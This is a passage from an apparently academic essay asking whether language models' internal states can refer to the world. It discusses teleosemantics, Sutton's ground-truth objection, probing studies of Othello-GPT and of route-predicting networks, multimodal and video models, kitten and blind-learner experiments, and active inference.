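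The theorem also idealises the learner. It starts from a rule that takes the state of the world as input, whereas the octopus has to guess the weather from earlier messages. It also describes the best possible solution without showing that ordinary training finds it. Dalla Riva's tests on small transformers define the world narrowly, too. Their "world states" are the languages in which books such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* appear, which are already facts about text.

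Liu and colleagues reach a related result without giving the model access to the world. They assume that hidden concepts, such as a topic or a mood, generate both the context and the next token. If the text nearly determines the concepts and some further conditions hold, the internal vectors of a model that predicts perfectly will be approximately a linear function of the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities given the context. But a hidden cause of text may be something in the writer's mind rather than in the world. If B wrongly believes that it rained overnight, B will write "damp", and an octopus that tracks B's belief will predict better than one that tracks whether the sand is wet.

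### Sutton and Patel on ground truth

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues that language models have no ground truth. In an interview published as *Richard Sutton* in September 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that imitating people gives a model a good prior, a set of starting beliefs that it can later improve through experience. Sutton replied that a prior has to be a first guess about some truth, and that a language model's training doesn't define any truth to guess at, so "there's no right thing to say."

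Sutton contrasted this with two kinds of learning. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that gets reward. When a system learns a model of the world, it predicts what will happen and then observes what does. A language model can predict what a person would say, but Sutton denied that it can predict what will happen. He also pointed out that in ordinary conversation nobody tells the model whether its response was right.

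Patel objected that in next-token prediction, a model predicts what comes next and updates on the surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world will give it in response. He added that predicting tokens isn't a real goal, because the model doesn't influence the tokens that arrive.

Sutton and Patel were partly describing different stages, pre-training and use. During pre-training, the model predicts the next token of text that somebody wrote, and each bad prediction changes its weights. When the model is in use, producing a token is an action, and the weights normally stay the same however the user responds. Sutton's complaint that nothing surprises a language model into changing is therefore fair for a model in use, at least as far as its weights go, but not for one in pre-training. Patel noted that even a model in use can abandon a failing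 approach halfway through a mathematics problem.

Sutton's own definition doesn't exclude text either. If predicting an event and then seeing what happens is enough for ground truth, the learner need not have caused the event. A forecaster who predicts rain can be wrong without affecting the weather. A person writing a sentence is also an event, so pre-training has a ground truth about what people wrote. The more defensible part of Sutton's argument is that this is the wrong truth for most purposes, since the model learns how people answer the question about gum but not what gum does.

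Adding a reward wouldn't change this by itself, since Sutton also says that the reward function is arbitrary. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel argues that imitation is a kind of reinforcement learning in which each episode lasts for one token and the reward depends on how well the model predicted "the true token". That token is true only in that it is the one on record. Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 when its sampled answer matches the stored answer and 0 otherwise. In the gum example, its average reward would be 0.68 if it answered "years" 80% of the time and 0.8 if it answered "years" every time, so "years" would be the right thing to say by Sutton's definition.

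Patel anticipates the objection that a model trained on next-token prediction only learns what a human was likely to say, and he agrees with it. He thinks it matters more whether imitation helps a model learn from ground truth later. He says it does, because developers have used reinforcement learning to train models that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and wrote whole applications, and he believes they couldn't have done this without starting from a model trained by imitation. This is a good answer to Sutton's claim that language models are a dead end. But Patel also concedes the narrower point about pre-training, since in his account the ground truth comes from the later reinforcement learning.

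He also replies that language models can teach people about biology and history, and that refusing to call what they have learned a "world model" would define the term by how a system learned rather than by what it can do. This is reasonable if a world model is a set of abilities, but it is less relevant to reference. Under teleosemantics, a model's abilities can't determine what its states are about, as the case of Swamp LLM shows.

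### Do pre-trained states represent only patterns of words?

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, applies the teleosemantic test to language models. It concludes that they have serious difficulty meeting the requirement of a selection history, and that the states of pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics, or which expressions tend to appear together. It gives a different account of fine-tuned models. The paper also holds that a system can have abilities relevant to the world, including understanding, without having states directed at the world, so it doesn't infer that pre-trained models must be incompetent.

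One argument for the claim about pre-training is that training strengthens a state when doing so makes the stored tokens more probable. It therefore seems possible to explain entirely in terms of words why a state that carries information about dogs survived. Cojocariu makes a similar point about teleosemantics, which became credible as an account of animals without language, whose states evolution selected for tasks such as feeding and fleeing. Cojocariu argues that the theory loses its force when the selection is for linguistic adequacy, and that a language model inherits its causal connection to the world from people and has no close connection of its own.

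Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, reaches a similar conclusion by treating language models as philosophers of science treat other models, such as a map or a set of equations. He argues that language models represent a class of appropriate linguistic production that their makers have constructed, and don't directly represent the world. His argument is about what a whole model represents for the people who use it, so it leaves open whether a particular state inside the model has content of its own.

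A defender might answer that the same argument would show that the frog doesn't represent flies, since every successful snap can also be described in terms of light patterns on the retina. Millikan's reply is that light patterns don't feed the frog. That reply doesn't apply to the language model, because success in pre-training consists only of matching a pattern of words, whether or not anything in the world corresponds to it. On Millikan's approach, this supports the ICML paper's conclusion.

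The phrase "co-occurrence statistics" may make the task sound too simple. Predicting text well can require more than counting which words appear together, and networks trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello have formed states that carry information about the board. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) treats large language models' confinement to text as the main obstacle to their representing the real world, but considers it possible that they do. A description in terms of words may also leave out why the words follow the patterns they do. The word "dog" follows its patterns partly because people use it to write about real dogs.

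### The record and what it records

Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, as does Grindrod, that text is part of the world and can connect a learner to distant things, just as most people learn about uranium from testimony. A model's states can therefore carry information about those things. But carrying information isn't enough to set a standard of success, which has to determine which outputs count as errors.

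The difference is easier to see in a temperature log than in text. Suppose a greenhouse thermometer always reads three degrees too high, and a program learns to predict its stored readings. When the air is at 20 degrees, the program scores best by predicting 23. Its score still depends on the air temperature, because a warmer afternoon would have produced a higher stored reading, and a program that ignored the change would have scored worse. Training on the log can correct the program's errors about rises and falls in temperature, but not the three-degree error.

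Correcting a model against a record therefore corrects it against the thing recorded only where the record follows that thing. Text follows the world closely in some respects and hardly at all in others. It is also less uniform than the greenhouse log, since some writers are careful and others guess, joke or lie. A model may learn to tell these writers apart, but to get the best score it has to predict the mistakes of each. Even a model with perfect knowledge of digestion would lose points if it failed to predict a forum post's mistake about digestion.

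A robot has a version of the same problem, because it also learns from a record, made by its sensors. If a faulty camera shows a lifted cup when the gripper is empty, training will reward the robot for failing to lift it. But a robot that keeps acting will get more readings of the same cup, perhaps from a touch sensor or another angle, and these may expose the fault. A stored text doesn't change, and the next-token loss scores predictions of it the same way whether or not the text is accurate.

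In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) make a similar distinction when judging a model's output. They call an output sound if an ideally well-informed person could have concluded each of its claims from reliable human sources. A sound output can still be false if the sources were false. In their framework, people can also consult the world through experience, but models cannot. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé therefore conclude that language models get around the grounding problem by using content that people have already grounded. Next-token loss is even further from measuring truth than soundness is, because it also scores a model against unreliable sources.

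Taken by itself, the next-token loss scores a model against the text, even where the text is factually wrong. But the formula alone can't explain why training kept a particular state. People who know what happens to swallowed gum write differently from people who don't, and a model might predict both better by having a state that carries information about digestion.

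## Can the pressure to predict text select for states that track the world?

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the pressure to predict text can select for states that track the world, at least in some domains. Their argument from pre-training is that people have far more ways to describe situations than there are situations to describe, so a network can predict text more efficiently by inferring which situation a text describes than by memorising which sentences go together. If training keeps an internal state for this reason, the state carries information about the situation and persists because it does so, as teleosemantics requires.

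### Memorising sentences or finding what they describe

Suppose a small world has ten possible states, each a kind of weather, and people have 1,000 sentences for each. Every training text consists of two sentences about the same state. To predict the second sentence from the first by memory alone, a model has to store every pair that can occur. Each state allows 1,000 × 1,000 pairs, so ten states allow 10 million. A model with a hidden variable for the weather only has to link each of the 10,000 sentences to its kind of weather and each kind of weather back to its 1,000 sentences, which takes 20,000 links in total.

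With K states and M phrasings of each, a model that memorises must store KM² pairings, while one that uses the hidden variable needs only 2KM links, which is fewer by a factor of M/2, or 500 here. The hidden variable also covers pairs that never occurred in training. If the corpus contains one million of the 10 million pairs, a model that memorises has no basis for predicting the other nine million, but a model that has linked every sentence to its weather can handle them all.

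Coelho Mollo and Millière connect this to the equivalence between prediction and compression. A program that compresses text can use a model's predictions to write each token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. The model with the lowest next-token loss therefore gives the shortest code for the text. They add that when text comes from a structured part of the world, the most efficient code separates the causes that produced the text.

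However, this code length leaves out the size of the model. In the weather example, a model that stored all 10 million pairs would reach the same loss as the model with 20,000 links, because both would give each possible second sentence a probability of 1/1,000. The next-token loss favours the hidden variable only when the network is too small to store every pair or has to predict pairs it has not seen. Both conditions probably hold when a network trains on a large share of the web.

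The example also doesn't settle whether the hidden variable stands for the weather or for ten classes of sentences that tend to occur together. Each class matches one kind of weather, so either reading fits. Experiments can show whether training produces such variables, and sometimes what they track.

### A network trained on lists of Othello moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Because a move can recolour discs placed much earlier, a list of past moves doesn't directly show which moves are now legal.

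In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from Othello games. Each move was a token for one of the 60 squares where players can place a disc. The network started with random weights and no information about the rules, the colours or which squares are neighbours. They trained one version on most of a collection of about 140,000 championship games, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

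On games it had not seen, the version trained on random games ranked an illegal move first 0.01% of the time. The championship version did so 5.17% of the time, and the untrained network 93.29%. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another network on 20 million games that never began with one particular move, which removed a quarter of all possible games. It predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

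Li and colleagues then looked for the board inside the network using probes, which are small classifiers trained separately to read a fact from a network's internal activity. The probes classified each square as empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activity, misclassified at least 20%.

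Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced this failure to the categories the probes used. The network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, which changes with every move, rather than whether it is black or white. When they trained linear probes to distinguish "mine", "yours" and "empty", the best was 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% for black, white and empty.

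A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues changed the network's activity partway through its computation until the probe read one square differently. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves missed as errors. Across 1,000 cases, the network averaged 2.68 errors without the change and 0.12 with it. Nanda and colleagues used a simpler edit, adding the vector for "mine" or "yours" to the activity, and reduced the average from 2.72 to 0.10.

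In another 1,000 cases, Li and colleagues altered the network's activity to match boards that no legal game can reach. The errors still fell, from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the best evidence that the network does more than recall what followed similar sequences of moves, since no legal sequence leads to those boards. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board and similar features of it.

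Coelho Mollo and Millière use Othello-GPT to illustrate how selection in pre-training can work. They argue that training kept the states that encode the board because those states helped the network predict legal moves, so carrying information about the board became their function.

The network doesn't always work out the whole board before it finds the legal moves, though. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which they could first read the whole board correctly with the layer at which they could first read the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves often came first, and this became more common towards the end. They suggest that simpler local rules may be enough by then, such as checking whether an empty square is surrounded by the player's own discs, because few squares are left and most of them are legal moves. Altering the encoded board still changed endgame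 predictions as expected, so the network seems to use both methods. Next-token training would be expected to produce this mix, because it reinforces anything that improves prediction, including shortcuts that don't use the board.

### Legal turns without a reliable map

A model may not need to track the board to predict legal moves. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns. Each column holds 1,000 discs, and players can legally choose any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

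Their tests therefore use longer continuations. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, the same continuations are possible after both, and the compression test checks whether a model's predictions reflect this. The distinction test checks whether a model identifies the continuations that are possible from one position but not from another.

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to networks trained on routes through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. The networks learned to predict the next turn from an origin, a destination and the turns so far. Some trained on shortest routes, some on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and some on random walks. Nearly 100% of the predicted turns were legal, but the maps the researchers reconstructed from the networks' routes had streets at impossible angles and flyovers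 above other streets. The networks' route planning also broke down when the researchers forced detours. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were very far from having recovered the street map. They found similar gaps in networks trained on Othello and on logic puzzles.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal activity of the network trained on random walks and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's position from this activity at least 90% of the time. Given an intersection and a turn, their probes identified the next intersection 89.2% of the time. They also edited the activity so that it represented the taxi at a different intersection near its goal. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network then chose the correct turn from the new position in more than half of the trials.

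Beckmann and colleagues attribute most of the network's mistakes to losing track of the taxi's position rather than to errors in the map. The network stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, so when the signal for the true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can overpower it. The network then picks a turn that is legal at that other intersection but illegal at the taxi's true position. This happens mostly on long rides that are unlike the training data. When they strengthened the signal for the true position after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success on detours rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, so the explanation accounts for only part of the breakdown there.

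The other networks did much worse. Beckmann and colleagues compared three that had all trained only to predict the next turn:

| Training routes | Intersections read correctly at least 90% of the time | Next intersection identified after a turn | Rides completed despite forced detours | Compression score (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes (smaller network) | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% | 0.101 |
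| Nearly shortest routes | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% | 0.054 |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% | 0.524 |

The networks in the last two rows are the same size, so the routes they trained on probably account for most of the difference. Random walks often include pointless turns and show what lies beyond them, which efficient routes rarely do. Passive pre-training can therefore produce an accurate map, but whether it does depends on which journeys happen to be in the stored data, and the network can't collect others.

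Planets provide a harder test. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other colleagues trained a network to predict the orbits of planets, which it did accurately. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the force on a planet at each point. If the network had learned something like Newton's mechanics, these examples should have been enough for it to pick up the law of gravity. Instead, the formula they found to fit its predicted forces was nonsensical.

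The network may still have tracked some features of the world. Kepler could describe the motion of the planets without knowing what force moved them, and a network that only has to predict positions may not need the force either. But the result shows that even in a domain with exact laws, a good predictor may not represent the simple cause of its data if another method predicts the stored data well enough.

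### Authors as hidden causes

The hidden cause of a text can also be a state of its author's mind, such as B's belief about the rain in the octopus example. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) claims that a language model sometimes infers part of what a text's writer believes, wants and intends, and that the inferred state then affects what the model writes next. In one example, a model continues a story in which somebody drops a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. If the story says that Pat is a physicist, the model has Pat predict that the two will fall at the same rate. If the story says that Pat has never seen the demonstration, the model has Pat predict that the ball will land first, and then explains that this is wrong.

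Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. Type A authors believed one set of propositions, type B authors believed another, and the rest believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article listed ten propositions that its author believed, without identifying the author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles. By the fifth proposition, a linear probe could identify the author's type from the network's activity with 98% accuracy. When he started the network in the average state it had for type A articles, 89% of its output matched type A.

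The same thing happened with real text. A network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, without their star ratings, developed a unit that indicated with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive or negative. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write positive or negative reviews.

An author's beliefs are facts outside the text, so these results support the claim that prediction can select for states that track more than words. But they don't show that the states track what the author is writing about. In Andreas's encyclopedia, it makes no difference which propositions are true. Reviews are more closely tied to the world because a broken kettle tends to get a bad review, but the unit would respond the same way to a bad review from somebody who had never used the kettle.

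Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Emergent Communication*, propose something similar for language as a whole. They suggest that people build models of the world by sensing and acting, and together encode these models in language. A language model then learns an approximation of this collective model, without modelling the world directly. The proposal is theoretical, but it would explain how a model could learn a great deal about the world along with the mistakes that people share.

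### When does a resemblance carry content?

Relations among a network's internal states often mirror relations in the world. In some language models, the states for similar colours lie close together, and other studies have found directions that correspond to latitude, longitude and historical time. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams examines what conditions such a correspondence must meet for the states to be about colours or places.

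A correspondence alone is little evidence of representation, because correspondences are easy to find. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might by chance match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog's brain would not represent asteroids. Following Shea, Williams therefore requires the system to exploit the correspondence. Later processing must respond to the relations among the internal states, and the system's success must depend on how well those relations match the thing represented. Rats appear to meet both requirements. They have neurons that are each active when the rat is in a particular place, and the links between these neurons mirror the distances between the places. Some models of how rats plan routes explain the rats' success by their use of this arrangement.

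Williams finds some evidence that processing in language models responds to relations of this kind. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that when a model names the capital of Poland, one of its layers adds a vector to its activity that changes the output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector when the prompt was about China produced "Beijing", although the addition had no effect in 37% of cases.

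Williams thinks that a model's training history determines its task, and therefore what counts as success. In his example, Poland moves its capital to Kraków and few people hear about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails at naming the capital but succeeds at predicting what people write. For a purely pre-trained model, the task is to predict probable text, even where most writers are wrong. The tasks of a model tuned on human judgements can include being right, he thinks, because raters reject some answers for being false.

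This doesn't settle what the pre-trained model's internal states are about. Williams thinks such a model might work out the true capital as an intermediate step and then adjust its answer for a writer who is bad at geography. It might instead rely on which city names people tend to write near which country names. For example, people may mention Australia more often with Sydney than with Canberra, its capital. To tell these possibilities apart, he suggests changing the arrangement of the internal states and measuring the effect on prediction. If making the arrangement match the real capitals more closely improves prediction more than making it match the word pattern more closely, the model is using the real relation. For a model tuned on human judgements, the test would instead measure whether more answers were true. Williams sees additional reason to expect such a model to have states with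 the function of matching the world.

A 2023 experiment by Yida Chen and colleagues comes close to this test. They shifted the internal coordinates that two language models had for cities. Shifting a city's coordinates away from its true location made the models much worse at identifying its country, while shifting them closer helped only a little. Williams points out that Chen's team compared the answers with the facts, although neither model had been tuned on human judgements, and that they didn't test a rival pattern among words. The result therefore shows that the models use these coordinates, but not whether they do so because the coordinates match the earth or because they match how people write about it.

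A 2026 study by Michael Lepori and others, cited by Beckmann and colleagues, found that language models can form representations from the text they are given but sometimes fail to use them when needed.

### A scribe's mistake

Othello-GPT can't show whether a state tracks the world or the record of it, because its training games contain no errors. A program generated the 20 million random games, so there was never a physical board. The rules determine the board position from the list of moves, so any state that tracks the position also tracks a complicated property of the list.

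To separate the two, suppose people play on a wooden board while a scribe writes down the moves. In Li and colleagues' version of the game, Black can open on C5, D6, E3 or F4. Black plays C5, but the scribe writes E3 by mistake. White can reply on C4, C6 or E6. If Black had really played E3, the legal replies would have been D3, F3 and F5. The two sets of replies have no square in common, so White's next move will show which of the two squares Black actually played.

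Suppose also that one in ten of the games recorded as opening on E3 really opened on C5, that the scribe makes no other mistakes, and that White replies at random. After reading "E3", the best predictor will give D3, F3 and F5 a probability of 0.3 each, and C4, C6 and E6 about 0.033 each. If the next token is "C4", Black must have opened on C5. From then on, the best predictor will base its predictions on the position on the wooden board, even though the transcript still lists E3 as the first move. A network that continued from E3 would keep predicting illegal moves, which would raise its loss. In this case, training favours a state that tracks the wooden board over one that matches the recorded moves.

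Now suppose an editor replaces every move in the transcripts that looks impossible with one that would be legal if Black had opened on E3. The later tokens then fit the mistaken position, and a network that somehow tracked the wooden board would have a higher loss. The same applies if the scribe's mistake is in the last move, since there are no later tokens to conflict with it and the network gets the lowest loss by predicting what the scribe wrote.

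Training on game records selects for a state that tracks the board only as long as the rest of the record depends on the board. The loss is still computed from the text, but when a record contains occasional mistakes and later entries follow the actual position, a model can predict the record best by correcting the mistakes. The objection that next-token loss can select only for copying the text is therefore too simple.

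A critic can still describe the selected state as tracking whatever determines the next entry. Coelho Mollo and Millière say in a footnote that general worries about indeterminate content are misguided if we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. That reply is less convincing here, because the choice between board and record is the point in dispute. They would have a better reply with the scribe's untidied transcripts, since training would have penalised a state that followed the record when it disagreed with the board. Othello-GPT's training never distinguished between the board and the record, so the claim that its states are about the board, and not about a property of the list, depends on how one solves the problem of the frog and the fly.

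### Why defenders limit the claim

Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that, in limited domains, pre-training can produce states about the world. They regard games as a special case, because a game has a fixed set of pieces, positions and legal moves, and its rules settle what counts as success. Every Othello transcript obeys the game's rules, so tracking the position helps a network predict nearly every move. Ordinary text has few such rigid rules.

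The weather example also shows where the argument weakens. If every situation has only one description, memorising takes one pairing per situation, while a hidden variable takes two links, so the saving disappears. The argument is strongest where people repeatedly describe the same few situations in many different ways and those situations keep affecting what they write. Routes through a city fit this well, as long as the routes wander enough. Swallowed gum is a poor fit because most of the thousands of people who have written about it repeat what they have heard, and nothing that happens inside anyone's stomach interrupts them the way White's reply exposes the scribe.

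Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest how a pre-trained model could acquire a task that involves the world while it is in use. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave language models a few examples that paired colour words with their red, green and blue values, then asked for the values of other colours. On one theory of how models learn from such examples, the network derives an objective from them and adjusts its activity to meet it, without changing its weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that if the task concerns colours, the objective does too.

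This is weaker than the argument from Othello. The examples are text, and if they consistently paired colour words with the wrong numbers, the same process would fit those numbers. Nothing checks an answer against a colour during the computation. The activity also lasts only while the model is processing that prompt, so it is doubtful that anything has been selected in the sense teleosemantics requires.

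## Does it help if the recordings are of sights and movements instead of text?

A model that learns colour words only from text never sees a colour. Training it on pictures, film or records of movement adds sights and movements to its data, but the model still learns passively from recordings. Interaction doesn't require such data, since a chatbot that asks questions and learns from the replies is interacting even though it handles only text. Any benefit from sights and movements might come from what the recordings contain, or it might depend on the learner having done the looking and moving itself.

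### The sensorigraph

In the 2023 version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant called the sensorigraph, which records everything a person perceives and every movement they make. Millions of people have one from birth. Engineers cut the recordings into chunks of perhaps five seconds and train a network, the S-model, to predict each chunk from the ones before it. Given a snippet of someone's recording, the trained S-model could continue it indefinitely, and nobody could tell the result from a real recording.

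The S-model would link the word "cup" to the look of cups, the sound they make on a table and the muscle commands for grasping one. It would therefore have ample sensorimotor grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this still wouldn't give it referential grounding. The S-model learns as a language model does, by predicting the next item in a stored sequence, and only the people who wore the implants interacted with the world.

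They think recordings of sights and movements are better than text. Signals from the eyes and muscles often mirror the structure of whatever caused them, while a written description contains only what language can express and the writer chose to mention. They place language models, models trained on captioned images and the S-model on a continuum, according to how much information about the world their data contain. In the abstract of the version published in 2026, they still hold that language models can be referentially grounded without images or a body.

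The extra information in film also lets the loss correct some mistakes that people make in their writing. Many people believe that a ball shot out of a curved tube will keep curving. A model trained on their writing has to predict that belief, but film shows the ball going straight whatever the person filming thinks, so a model that predicted a curve would have a higher loss. Film has limits too, because people choose what to record and sometimes stage it, and a camera doesn't register how heavy a cup is. Every kind of recording leaves some states of the world indistinguishable, as Dalla Riva showed for text.

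Coelho Mollo and Millière were more sceptical of image models than of language models. Their example is CLIP, a 2021 model that uses one network to turn images into vectors and another to do the same for captions. During training, CLIP receives a batch of images and captions and must give the highest similarity to the pairs that belong together, a method called contrastive learning. This connects words to pictures, but they see no obvious way that it gives CLIP a task whose success depends on the world. If the dataset pairs a photograph of a wolf with the caption "my dog", the training treats that pairing as correct. They therefore consider CLIP a worse candidate for reference than a text-only model tuned on human judgements, an implication they call surprising.

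That verdict is harder to extend to the S-model. The argument about text was that a network can predict many different descriptions more efficiently by tracking the situation behind them, and a cup can be seen in even more ways than it can be described. A network that has to predict the next few seconds of sight would benefit from tracking a cup that has gone behind a teapot, since the cup may come out on the other side. Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta found evidence of this in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025). They showed pairs of clips to a model trained on video. One clip in each pair was possible and the other impossible, for example because an object failed to reappear from behind a screen. On one set of tests, the model's prediction error was higher for the impossible clip in 98% of pairs, although it did much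 worse on two other sets. Training on video can evidently produce internal states that track hidden objects, even if the model has never moved an object.

Images also change how models handle words. Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026) report in *Grounded Concreteness* that vision–language models gain most on concrete inputs and rate the concreteness of words more like people do. These gains concern links between words and pictures, so they bear on sensorimotor grounding but leave the question of reference open.

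### The kitten in the gondola

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein published an experiment that separated what an animal sees from whether its own movements produce what it sees. They raised eight of ten pairs of kittens in darkness until they were eight to twelve weeks old. Each of these pairs then spent three hours a day inside a drum painted with vertical stripes and the rest of the day in the dark. In the drum, one kitten walked around in a harness attached to a pivoting bar. The other rode in a small gondola at the other end, which the bar carried through matching turns and circles. Both kittens therefore saw much the same moving stripes, but only one caused the movement by walking. The remaining two pairs had spent time in the light earlier, while holders kept them from moving about.

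Held and Hein then tested whether the kittens could use their eyes to guide movement. They lowered each one towards a table edge to see if it would stretch out its paws, and moved an object towards its face to see if it would blink. They also put it on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a surface just beneath one side and a deep drop beneath the other. The active kittens stretched out their paws and blinked, and they always stepped down on the shallow side. Their passive partners failed the paw and blink tests when the active kittens passed, and they stepped down on the deep side about as often as on the shallow one. Both groups' pupils responded to light, and both followed moving objects with their eyes.

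After 48 hours of running free in a lit room, the passive kittens passed the paw and cliff tests. Most of the active kittens had needed only about 30 hours in the drum, so 48 hours was enough time to learn everything from the beginning. The quick recovery therefore doesn't show that the passive weeks had already taught the kittens most of what they needed.

Later researchers disputed why the passive kittens had failed. The kittens may have stopped paying attention to a scene that they couldn't affect. In the 1980s, Richard Walk and colleagues reported that kittens that had stayed still but watched toy cars went on to avoid the deep side of a visual cliff, which suggests that attention can produce some of the learning that Held and Hein attributed to movement. However, in an experiment that Hein, Held and Gower published in 1970, each kitten used one eye while walking and the other while being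 carried. The kitten could guide its movements only with the eye it had used while walking. General boredom or fear would have affected both eyes, though a kitten might still have paid more attention while walking.

All the main tests also required the kittens to move, so a passive kitten might have seen the drop but not known how to move its legs in response. If so, the experiment shows that acting teaches an animal to use vision to guide its movements, but not that acting is necessary for seeing depth.

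The passive kitten in the gondola received its partner's view but not its partner's muscle commands, whereas the S-model would receive each person's views from the sensorigraph together with the commands that produced them. The kitten could also move its head and legs a little, but its leg movements had no effect on where it went, so its experience was evidence that legs are useless for getting around. A model trained on film alone would be a closer equivalent of the passive kitten.

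### What people and models learn without acting on the thing itself

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Wai Keen Vong, Wentao Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on recordings from a head-mounted camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of six and 25 months. They used 61 hours of video, about 1% of his waking hours, and transcripts of about 37,500 utterances he heard. The network learned by the same contrastive method as CLIP, matching what somebody said with what was in view at the time.

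Vong and colleagues gave the network a word, such as "ball", and four frames from the child's recordings. It chose the right frame 61.6% of the time across 22 words, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, which had trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the web, scored 66.7%. When the researchers shuffled the utterances so that they no longer matched the frames, accuracy fell to 26.7%, so the network was learning from words and sights that occurred together. On pictures of unfamiliar examples of 64 kinds of object, shown on white backgrounds, the network scored 34.7%, again with four options.

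So a passive learner can get the beginnings of a vocabulary from a very small sample of one child's experience. But the sample came from an active child, who turned towards what interested him and picked things up, and whose parents talked about what he was looking at. The network benefited from his choices even though it made none of its own. It also learned from transcripts, so it didn't have to find words in a stream of sound. And the study mostly tested names for visible things, which leaves out much of what a two-year-old knows.

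People born blind show how much a learner can get from testimony alone. In 1978, Gloria Marmor asked blind and sighted students to judge how similar pairs of colours are. The students who had been blind from birth had learned from how people talk that orange is close to red and far from blue, and their judgements produced an arrangement close to the colour wheel.

In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues found that blind and sighted participants agreed less often about the colours of particular objects, which can be learned at a glance. But they agreed about which kinds of things have a consistent colour. Two lemons are more likely to match than two cars, for example, and a stop sign has its colour for a reason. Both groups extended this to made-up objects on an imaginary island, so the blind participants weren't just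 repeating sentences they had heard. In 2020, Xiaoying Wang, Yanchao Bi and colleagues compared brain activity in blind and sighted people as they thought about the colours of fruit and vegetables. A region at the front of the temporal lobe reflected those colours in both groups, while visual areas that process colour did so only in sighted people.

If a person blind from birth can think and talk about red, referring to a property doesn't require having seen it, let alone having changed it. Most philosophers would accept this, because blind people belong to a community in which others can pick out red things. A language model is in a similar position with colour, but blind people have spent their lives handling lemons and avoiding cars, so they can connect what they hear about colour to things they already know by other means. A model trained only on text has no such knowledge. The studies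 of blind people show that testimony can fill a gap in someone's experience, but not that it could replace all of it.

### Why active inference makes control essential

In *Generating meaning* (2024), Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues argued that passive models lack control. Brains and generative AI both predict, but an organism's model must also capture how its own actions will affect its senses and keep those effects within bounds. Organisms can intervene in their surroundings and "constantly put their best models to the test", which Pezzulo and colleagues consider essential to genuine understanding.

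Their argument draws on active inference, a theory that treats perception and action as two ways of reducing prediction error. The surprise of an observation o is −ln p(o), where p(o) is the probability that the organism's model gave to it, and this has the same form as the next-token loss. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a textbook, explains that an organism can change its model to fit the world through perception, or change the world to fit its model through action. Someone who expects to be warm but feels cold can change o by putting on a coat, while a language model in pre-training can lower its loss only by changing p.

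Defenders of the theory argue that an animal that acts only to avoid surprise would still leave a dark, silent room, because its model also predicts that it will be fed, warm and unhurt. Evolution has largely fixed these predictions, so they work as goals. If the animal stays in the room hungry, the signals from its stomach soon become very surprising. *A tale of two densities* makes the related point that an organism's generative model is a control system that guides actions to keep the organism alive, and it can do this without accurately representing everything around it.

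An organism also acts to find things out. Suppose a cup with a lid is equally likely to be full or empty, and lifting the cup gives the right answer nine times out of ten. Staring at the lid reveals nothing, while lifting the cup reduces the uncertainty by 0.368 nats on average. Knowing the weather reduced the octopus's uncertainty about B's messages about the sand by the same amount. But the octopus could learn about the weather only what B's messages happened to reveal, while the organism can choose the action that will reveal the most.

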